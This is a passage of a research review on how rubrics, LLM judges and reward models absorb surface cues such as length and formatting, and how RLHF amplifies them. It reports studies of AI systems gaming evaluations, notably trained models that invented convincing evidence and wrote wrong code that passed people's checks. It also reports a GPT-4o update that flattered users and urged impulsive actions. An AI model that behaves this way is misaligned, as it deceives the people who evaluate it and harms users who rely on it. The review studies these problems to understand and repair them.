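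Zhang and colleagues tested five methods of generating rubrics. The methods recovered between 26 and 54 per cent of the experts' criteria, and more than half of the criteria that each method produced matched nothing on the experts' lists. Adding more generated rubrics left accuracy flat or slightly lower. Adding more of the experts' criteria raised it, in Gemini-3-Flash's case from 75.4 per cent with two criteria to 85.3 per cent with eight.

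The experts' criteria made the question clearer, but they also told the judge that the conversion was impossible and that the interest rate was missing, which a judge might not have worked out alone. The results are good evidence that expert rubrics improve labels on misleading pairs, but the improvement could come from the experts' knowledge as easily as from a better definition of "good".

Even when an expert writes the rubric, the judge still has to decide how to apply it. One LLM judge found that both answers failed a requirement, then chose the answer that met four of the five criteria, as if all five counted equally. Another found that both answers met every criterion, so it chose between them for a reason that wasn't in the rubric. Surface cues can affect the choice again when answers tie like this, and the lawyers' rubrics produced ties on most criteria. The forum post *not all judges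 are equal the letter vs the spirit* describes an LLM judge that correctly explained what was wrong with an answer but passed it because it met the guideline's literal wording.

### Scoring criteria together or apart

A rater who scores all the criteria at once may let one impression affect them all (the halo effect). Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested whether scoring the criteria separately brings LLM judges' scores closer to people's. The human scores came from existing datasets of school essays and of answers to instructions. Only the LLM judges saw the edited rubrics, so the results don't show how people would respond to the edits.

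The table shows GPT-4o's results for the answers to instructions. Agreement is Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the answers in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

| How GPT-4o judged the answers | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.54 |
| One overall score, with three examples | 0.59 |
| Yes-or-no questions, all in one prompt | 0.17 |
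| Yes-or-no questions, each in its own prompt | 0.46 |
| Each in its own prompt, with three examples | 0.47 |

When GPT-4o answered every question in one prompt, it said "yes" far too often. Separate prompts largely fixed this, but the answers still matched human judgments less closely than the overall scores did. The comparison isn't quite fair because the answers and the overall scores were compared with different sets of human scores. Still, breaking a judgment into parts doesn't guarantee higher agreement.

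For the essays, GPT-4o agreed with people more when it scored each criterion separately and saw examples and background information. On word choice in one set of essays, agreement rose from 0.44 to 0.55. Llama, the other judge, gained less from examples and sometimes did worse with them. Huynh and colleagues also found that agreement tended to fall when the criteria were complicated or the rules for combining scores were strict, such as ranking one essay above another only if it was at least as good on every criterion. These results don't show whether the scores became more valid.

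A long list of rules can change how a judge applies each one. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked six LLM judges whether responses broke any of 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published specification for its models. The judges saw the rules both one at a time and as a full list. In one response, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no major violations when it saw all 57.

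Depending on the judge, verdicts changed significantly for 65 to 79 per cent of the rules, almost always towards leniency. The share of responses on which the two methods conflicted rose from roughly 10–30 per cent with two rules to 40–80 per cent with all 57. Requiring a verdict on each rule before the overall one reduced the conflict for three judges but increased it for two. Training a judge to be consistent and rewriting the rules both helped.

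Part of this rise would happen even if judges read the full list perfectly. If a judge who sees one rule at a time wrongly reports a violation 2 per cent of the time, independently for each rule, about 4 per cent of harmless responses would get at least one false alarm with two rules, and 68 per cent would with 57 rules. This accumulation can't explain the leniency on individual rules, but that leniency could still reflect fewer false alarms rather than more missed violations. Liao and colleagues had no agreed right answers that would distinguish the two.

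It isn't known whether people become more lenient in the same way. But raters have more reason to skim a long guideline, and they can more easily overlook one sentence about accuracy among 57 than among five. A sponsor who wants accuracy to decide every comparison would do well to ask raters about accuracy separately.

### Refining a guideline until people agree

Before writing a rubric, a project can refine its guideline in calibration rounds. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024) measured how much this helps an LLM that labels text for management research in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*. The tasks included sorting business proposals by type and finding the point at which a customer-service conversation breaks down. Three research assistants repeated these rounds until they agreed well on a new sample at the first attempt, and then wrote the guideline.

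GPT-4o agreed more with human labels when it used the refined guideline than with a first draft or an existing guideline. Cohen's kappa rose by 0.1 to 0.5 in all six tasks. However, the human labels came from the assistants who had written the refined guideline, so the test shows only that the refined guideline conveys their standard better than the other two do.

Cheng and colleagues recognise the general problem and give a formula for it. With two possible labels, and human labels that are wrong a share *e* of the time, it becomes:

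Agreement with people = (1 − 2*e*) × true accuracy + *e* + shared tendency

The last term is the agreement beyond what independent raters would reach. Suppose an LLM is right 80 per cent of the time and people are right 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 74 per cent of items. If the LLM also gets wrong every item that people get wrong, they agree on 90 per cent, even though the LLM is no more accurate. A surface cue that misleads both could have this effect.

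The study also tested the finished guideline on people who hadn't helped write it. Three other research assistants used it to label the same kinds of text, and in every task they agreed with each other less than the guideline's writers had. When the task was to sort customer messages by intent, kappa was 0.61 among the writers and 0.23 among the newcomers.

The guideline evidently left out some of what the authors had learned from their discussions. They had also had more practice, so the wording isn't the only problem. A sponsor who gives a carefully refined guideline to a new group of raters shouldn't assume that it will work as well for them. Even precise wording doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, five LLM judges applied 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, and for 20 of those rules they disagreed in more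 than half of the scenarios.

### Criteria that people find while grading

It is hard to write a rubric in advance because people often don't know what they want until they have seen some answers. *Who Validates the Validators?* describes this criteria drift among nine professional developers of LLM applications. They checked whether a model had correctly picked out well-known people, companies and other entities from tweets. They graded the outputs with a thumbs up or down and used a tool that suggested criteria and turned them into automatic checks.

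Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of mistake they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Others hadn't considered whether a model that found "#Nike" in a tweet should list Nike, leave it out or keep the hashtag, and one said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

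The two people who graded some outputs before choosing criteria found this useful, and one who hadn't said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. But grading first can lower a standard as well as clarify it. The participants who relaxed the rule about proper nouns may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have adjusted it to what the model could do. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* found similar changes and raised the same doubt about whether people were discovering their criteria or fitting them to the particular outputs they saw. If those outputs are all long and neatly formatted, length and formatting could easily end up in the rubric.

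Fixing the criteria too early can also lead raters to give grades they disagree with. One participant in *Who Validates the Validators?* twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. Those grades would have scored well on a consistency check.

In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), users of another evaluation tool kept revising their criteria as they worked. Their final lists differed in how specific they were and in whether they included examples or exclusions. Two raters who each write their own rubric may therefore be no closer to a common standard than two raters without one.

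The experts for *RubricBench* wrote criteria from the request alone to avoid fitting them to the answers. This works well when the request determines what a good answer needs, as with the cake tins, but it can miss mistakes that nobody foresaw. A reasonable compromise is to draft the rubric from the request, try it on a small sample, and add a criterion only if someone can justify it without pointing to an answer. "The user needs to know how deep the cake will be" is an acceptable reason, but "the better answers had headings" is not. The project should then finalize the rubric, relabel the sample, and record which version each rater used. It will need to repeat this process when a new model makes new kinds of mistakes.

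### When a rubric becomes a new surface

A rater can satisfy a criterion such as "explains its reasoning" by glancing at the answer and finding the word "because". The rubric then adds another surface cue, with official points attached. The better criteria below can't be met by form alone:

| Form can satisfy this | The rater has to check this |
|---|---|
| Explains its reasoning | Says that the square tin has the larger area |
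| Cites a source | Cites a source that supports the claim |
| Sounds suitably cautious | Says that the interest rate is missing |
| Covers the topic thoroughly | Mentions each of the three deadlines in the contract |

A sponsor can test each criterion by asking whether a wrong answer could earn the point. If so, training a model on the scores may produce more answers that contain "because" without improving the reasoning.

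Rubrics are most promising where a good answer must get a few specific things right and an expert can list them in advance. They are less suited to qualities such as persuasiveness, which a lawyer may recognise in a brief but struggle to break into points. Raters could also combine the two methods by first checking the requirements that every answer must meet, then making an overall choice between the answers that pass. Length might still influence that choice, but if raters actually do the checks, a longer answer with a serious mistake could no longer beat a correct one.

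Pairwise choices are cheaper to collect, however. At the median times in *JudgmentBench*, 100 hours of lawyers' work produces about 3,100 pairwise choices but only about 1,270 rubric scores. The extra choices are useful if the lawyers tend to prefer better legal work, but if they tend to prefer longer documents, the sponsor gets a more precise measurement of length. A small set of known-answer pairs, balanced for length as in a calibration round, would show which they prefer before the project pays for the rest.

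## Training experiments: what models learn from labels driven by surface cues

Training can turn raters' slight bias towards a surface cue into a strong one in the model. A rater who picks the longer answer a little too often does limited harm in any one comparison, but an LLM trained on many such choices may pad its answers to every user.

### How a slight lean grows

If raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 55.7 per cent of the time, length contributes about 0.23 to their choices in the theory section's formula.

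A reward model can use length to predict the labels on any topic, whereas predicting them from accuracy requires knowledge of the facts in each case. If the model learns the raters' preference for longer answers exactly, it scores the longer answer 0.23 higher. It therefore ranks the longer answer first every time, even though the raters picked the shorter one 44 per cent of the time.

The developer then tunes the LLM towards higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an ideal version of this process, with unlimited labels and perfect tuning. In that case, each answer's share of the LLM's output changes in proportion:

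new share ∝ old share × e^(score / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. The table assumes that the LLM wrote the long answer half the time before training.

| β | Share of long answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 0.04 | over 99% |

Real training doesn't reach this ideal. But a developer can't just raise β, because a strong penalty also limits real improvements. In practice, length is also easier to increase than correctness, because an LLM can lengthen any answer but may lack the knowledge to correct one.

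Answers can also grow longer when the reward model gives no credit for length itself. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarise the paper's main result for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear: whether training makes an LLM more agreeable depends on whether its more agreeable answers tend to score higher, for whatever reason. By the same logic, if an LLM's longer answers are more accurate, rewarding accuracy will lengthen its answers. Longer answers alone therefore don't prove that the labels were biased.

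### Length in three datasets

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tracked response length through each stage of training on three datasets. The labels came from human raters for WebGPT, upvotes for StackExchange, and a program for RLCD. They measured length in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| | WebGPT | StackExchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that favour the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
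| Labels the reward model predicts correctly | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

To get the last row, they sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and checked how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT it hardly rose, so the LLM had raised its score almost entirely by writing longer answers.

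WebGPT's labels showed the weakest preference for longer answers, but training on them showed the strongest dependence on length. The reward model seems to have learned little besides length, since it predicted only about 6 per cent more of the labels than a rule that always picks the longer answer. It was unsure about most pairs, but when it was confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, even in pairs where the label favoured the shorter one.

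Singhal and colleagues suspect that a small number of easy pairs, in which the longer answer won, dominated the reward model's training. But when they retrained on about half the data, keeping pairs that the first reward model had predicted with low confidence, the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT fell only from 0.72 to 0.67. Easy pairs therefore explain at most part of the correlation.

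Another experiment replaced the reward model with a score for how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting LLM beat its starting version in 56 per cent of comparisons, against 58 per cent with the usual reward model. LLM judges made these comparisons and may favour length themselves. But the longest of eight answers from the starting LLM won only 48 per cent of comparisons, even though those answers were longer, so training on length must have changed something about the answers besides their length.

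### A few hundred pairs that favour lists

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how many biased labels it takes to bias a reward model. They removed every answer with lists or bold text from a public dataset, then added pairs of answers that were identical except for that formatting and labelled the formatted one as better. Finally, they tested the reward model on 200 new pairs of the same kind for each format. An unbiased reward model should score the formatted answer higher about half the time.

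| Added pairs, relative to the original data | List wins | Bold text wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | not tested |

The full dataset had about 71,600 pairs, so 0.7 per cent is at most about 500.

The bias was unusually easy to learn in this experiment because the added answers differed only in formatting, and the rest of the data had no formatted answers from which the model could learn a different rule. In ordinary labels, a long or neatly formatted answer also differs in content and sometimes loses. The win rates also don't show how large the bias was, because a list wins whether the reward model scores it slightly or much higher. The result shows that a cue can affect a reward model even if it affects few labels, but it doesn't mean that one careless label in a hundred will ruin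 a dataset.

The researchers then used biased reward models to train LLMs, which began to use more lists and bold text. The effect was stronger when the reward model kept scoring new answers from the LLM than when the LLM learned from one fixed set of answers. With new answers, an LLM that gets higher scores for using a few more lists can use still more in the next round.

### Reward models compared with people

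*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compared four newer reward models' judgments with people's on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to add one feature (length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness), then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing two rewrites kept the rewriting itself from favoring one answer. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the reward models' scores.

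The reward models scored the longer answer higher in 60.1 per cent of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7 per cent. For answers with more jargon, the figures were 47.5 and 20.9 per cent. The reward models scored the structured answer higher in 89.5 per cent of pairs, and people preferred it about as often. Across all five features, reward models and people disagreed on 39.4 per cent of pairs.

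The researchers looked for the source of this gap in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair used a list, the labels favoured that answer 65.5 per cent of the time, compared with 54.4 per cent for jargon. The researchers conclude that reward models exaggerate small imbalances in their training data.

That explanation fits jargon better than it fits length or vagueness. The training labels slightly favoured jargon, while the people in the test clearly disliked it, so part of the gap between the reward models and the test raters may be a difference between two groups of raters. The labels in the sample and the test raters' choices were related to length and vagueness in about the same way, so the sample doesn't explain why the reward models favoured these features more than people did. The cause could be elsewhere in the training data, or in the language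 models that developers used to build the reward models.

### Answers that persuade without being correct

Training can also make errors harder for people to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained LLMs to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether a story answer was correct and ten minutes to judge a program. For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one made for the task and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

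| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in answers that people accepted (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong answers accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. On the story questions, the trained LLM invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed the simple tests that people wrote to check them.

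People probably accepted these answers because they were hard to check. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, and people used the full three minutes. Unclear instructions can't explain the result, since people were asked only whether the answer was correct, and on the story questions they earned $3 for a right judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one.

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later checked the code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the reward models never received the stories. The LLM received only the first few hundred tokens, which in about 87 per cent of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. This changes what the experiment shows about training, because a reward model without the story can score little besides how convincing an answer sounds, and an LLM that can't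 find the right answer can still learn to sound convincing.

The three researchers repeated the training with the general reward model. They used a newer LLM, gave both models the full story and had the LLM reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't retest the other two setups or repeat the human judgments.

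Wen and colleagues said that the limits were deliberate, because real raters often can't read a long source either. The original experiment is therefore still useful for showing what happens when models are trained on judgments that nobody could check, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training makes LLMs misleading.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April because the update flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

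The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are open-ended, so a thumbs up could mean that an answer was correct, was kind, or agreed with the user. OpenAI says that such feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

But the company changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked useful alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Neither this account nor the shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, describes a test that removed only the thumbs data. So we don't know how much of the problem that data caused, or whether a more specific question would have prevented it.

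Users who pressed thumbs up because they liked a flattering answer were responding honestly, not drifting from a guideline. OpenAI already had a written standard, its Model Spec, that discouraged sycophancy, but nobody had asked users to apply it, and the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it.

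### Repairing the bias afterwards

The most direct fix is to subtract points for length. Singhal and colleagues found that this penalty made training fail on two of their three datasets. On the third, RLCD, it cut the average answer from 94 to 72 tokens, but LLM judges preferred these answers to those from training without the penalty only 44 per cent of the time.

They also tried balancing the training data by dropping pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length.

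| | WebGPT | StackExchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with length, before and after | 0.72, −0.13 | 0.55, −0.09 | 0.67, 0.62 |
| Labels predicted correctly, before and after | 61.5%, 52.6% | 70%, 61.9% | 80%, 73.1% |
| Wins against usual training | no result | 57% | 44% |

Balancing worked well on StackExchange, where the LLM won more often with shorter answers. On WebGPT, it left a reward model barely better than guessing. Removing a cue from the data doesn't add information about quality that the labels never recorded. Balancing also discards data, which may account for some of the loss in accuracy.

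Zhang and colleagues removed every answer with lists or bold text from their training data. This eliminated 57 per cent of their pairs, and the resulting reward model did worse on a benchmark. Training a reward model to score quality and formatting separately worked better. It cut the model's preference for lists from 92.5 to 54 per cent, with almost no drop in its benchmark score.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* took the opposite approach and added data. The researchers had GPT-4o add a feature, such as jargon, to answers that raters had already rejected, then trained the reward models further on these pairs. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness. The changes for length, structure and sycophancy were too small to distinguish from chance, though disagreement rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, perhaps because the new pairs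 taught the reward models to penalize features that people didn't mind.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) found sycophancy in all five reward models tested, although the four newer ones showed much less of it than the oldest. Sycophancy may be especially hard to remove because a reward model's internal signal for it overlaps with the signal for quality, so subtracting the sycophancy signal also damages the quality signal.

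### When one cue replaces another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one cue from the reward can lead a model to exploit others instead, because the pressure to exploit cues remains. They trained a small LLM with and without a length penalty, four times each.

| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
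| Confidence that the LLM expressed (0–1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

With the length penalty, confidence rose slightly and accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, though scores on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. One plausible reason is that hedging takes words, so a penalty on length discourages it. But the results don't prove that pressure moved from length to confidence, because the rise in confidence was small and the LLM may have made more mistakes simply because it wrote less before settling on an answer.

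Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects. The same repaired reward model can have different effects depending on which LLM a developer trains with it. To check a repair, the developer therefore has to optimize an LLM against the reward model, then measure accuracy and other cues in the new answers. They reviewed 30 published works on repairs, and none reported enough to confirm success this way.

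After one repair for length bias was retested, four of the five reward models tended to give higher rewards to shorter answers when the answers were to the same prompt. In three of those four, this bias was stronger than the original bias toward longer answers, even though the average correlation between reward and length across all prompts had fallen from 0.316 to 0.037.

### Clearer guidelines or later repairs

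Developers can make repairs only if they know which cue to look for, and a length penalty applies equally to useful and useless words. A clearer guideline could help even with cues nobody has thought of, because it tells raters what to look for. However, a guideline that only warns against length might lead raters to rely on another cue, such as confidence.

The two approaches may also fix different problems. The table shows the results of applying the training formula to the invented weights from the proposed experiment on guidelines (0.69 for both accuracy and length with a vague guideline, 1.79 for accuracy and 0.41 for length when the guideline states accuracy). The calculations use a β of 0.1 and assume that, before training, the LLM writes each of the two answers half the time.

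| The LLM can write | Result with vague guideline | Result with accuracy stated |
|---|---|---|
| A short correct answer or a long false one | Long false answer 50% of the time | Under 0.1% |
| Two correct answers, one of them padded | Padded answer over 99% of the time | 98% |

Telling raters that accuracy comes first almost eliminates the long false answers but leaves nearly all of the padding, because even a slight preference for length decides between answers that are otherwise equal. A developer might therefore need both a clear guideline to protect accuracy and a mild length penalty to limit padding.

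No study seems to have compared LLMs trained on labels from clear guidelines with LLMs trained on labels from unclear ones. The closest evidence from human labels comes from two projects described earlier, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a grid game, and the *Skywork-Reward-V2* project measured only benchmark scores, not how heavily the model relied on surface cues. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) found that LLMs generally did better after training on clearer instructions, but these instructions were users' requests rather than guidelines for raters, and a reward model supplied the labels.

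Two of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues analysed also hint that labels may depend less on surface features when the rater scores named qualities. GPT-4 labelled both datasets, scoring four named qualities in UltraFeedback and making a general choice in AlpacaEval. Preferred answers were 13 per cent longer than rejected ones in UltraFeedback and 36 per cent longer in AlpacaEval. Bold text was 1.2 times as common in preferred answers as in rejected ones in UltraFeedback and 2.5 times as common in AlpacaEval, but the ratio for lists was the same in both. The datasets contain different answers, so the named qualities may not be the reason for the differences.

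Researchers could test this directly by extending the proposed experiment on guidelines. They would train a reward model on the labels from each guideline, use each reward model to tune the same LLM several times, and compare the tuned models' answers for accuracy, length and confidence. If both groups of models padded their answers equally, but the group trained on labels from the vague guideline made more mistakes, the clearer guideline would have prevented some mistakes without reducing the padding.
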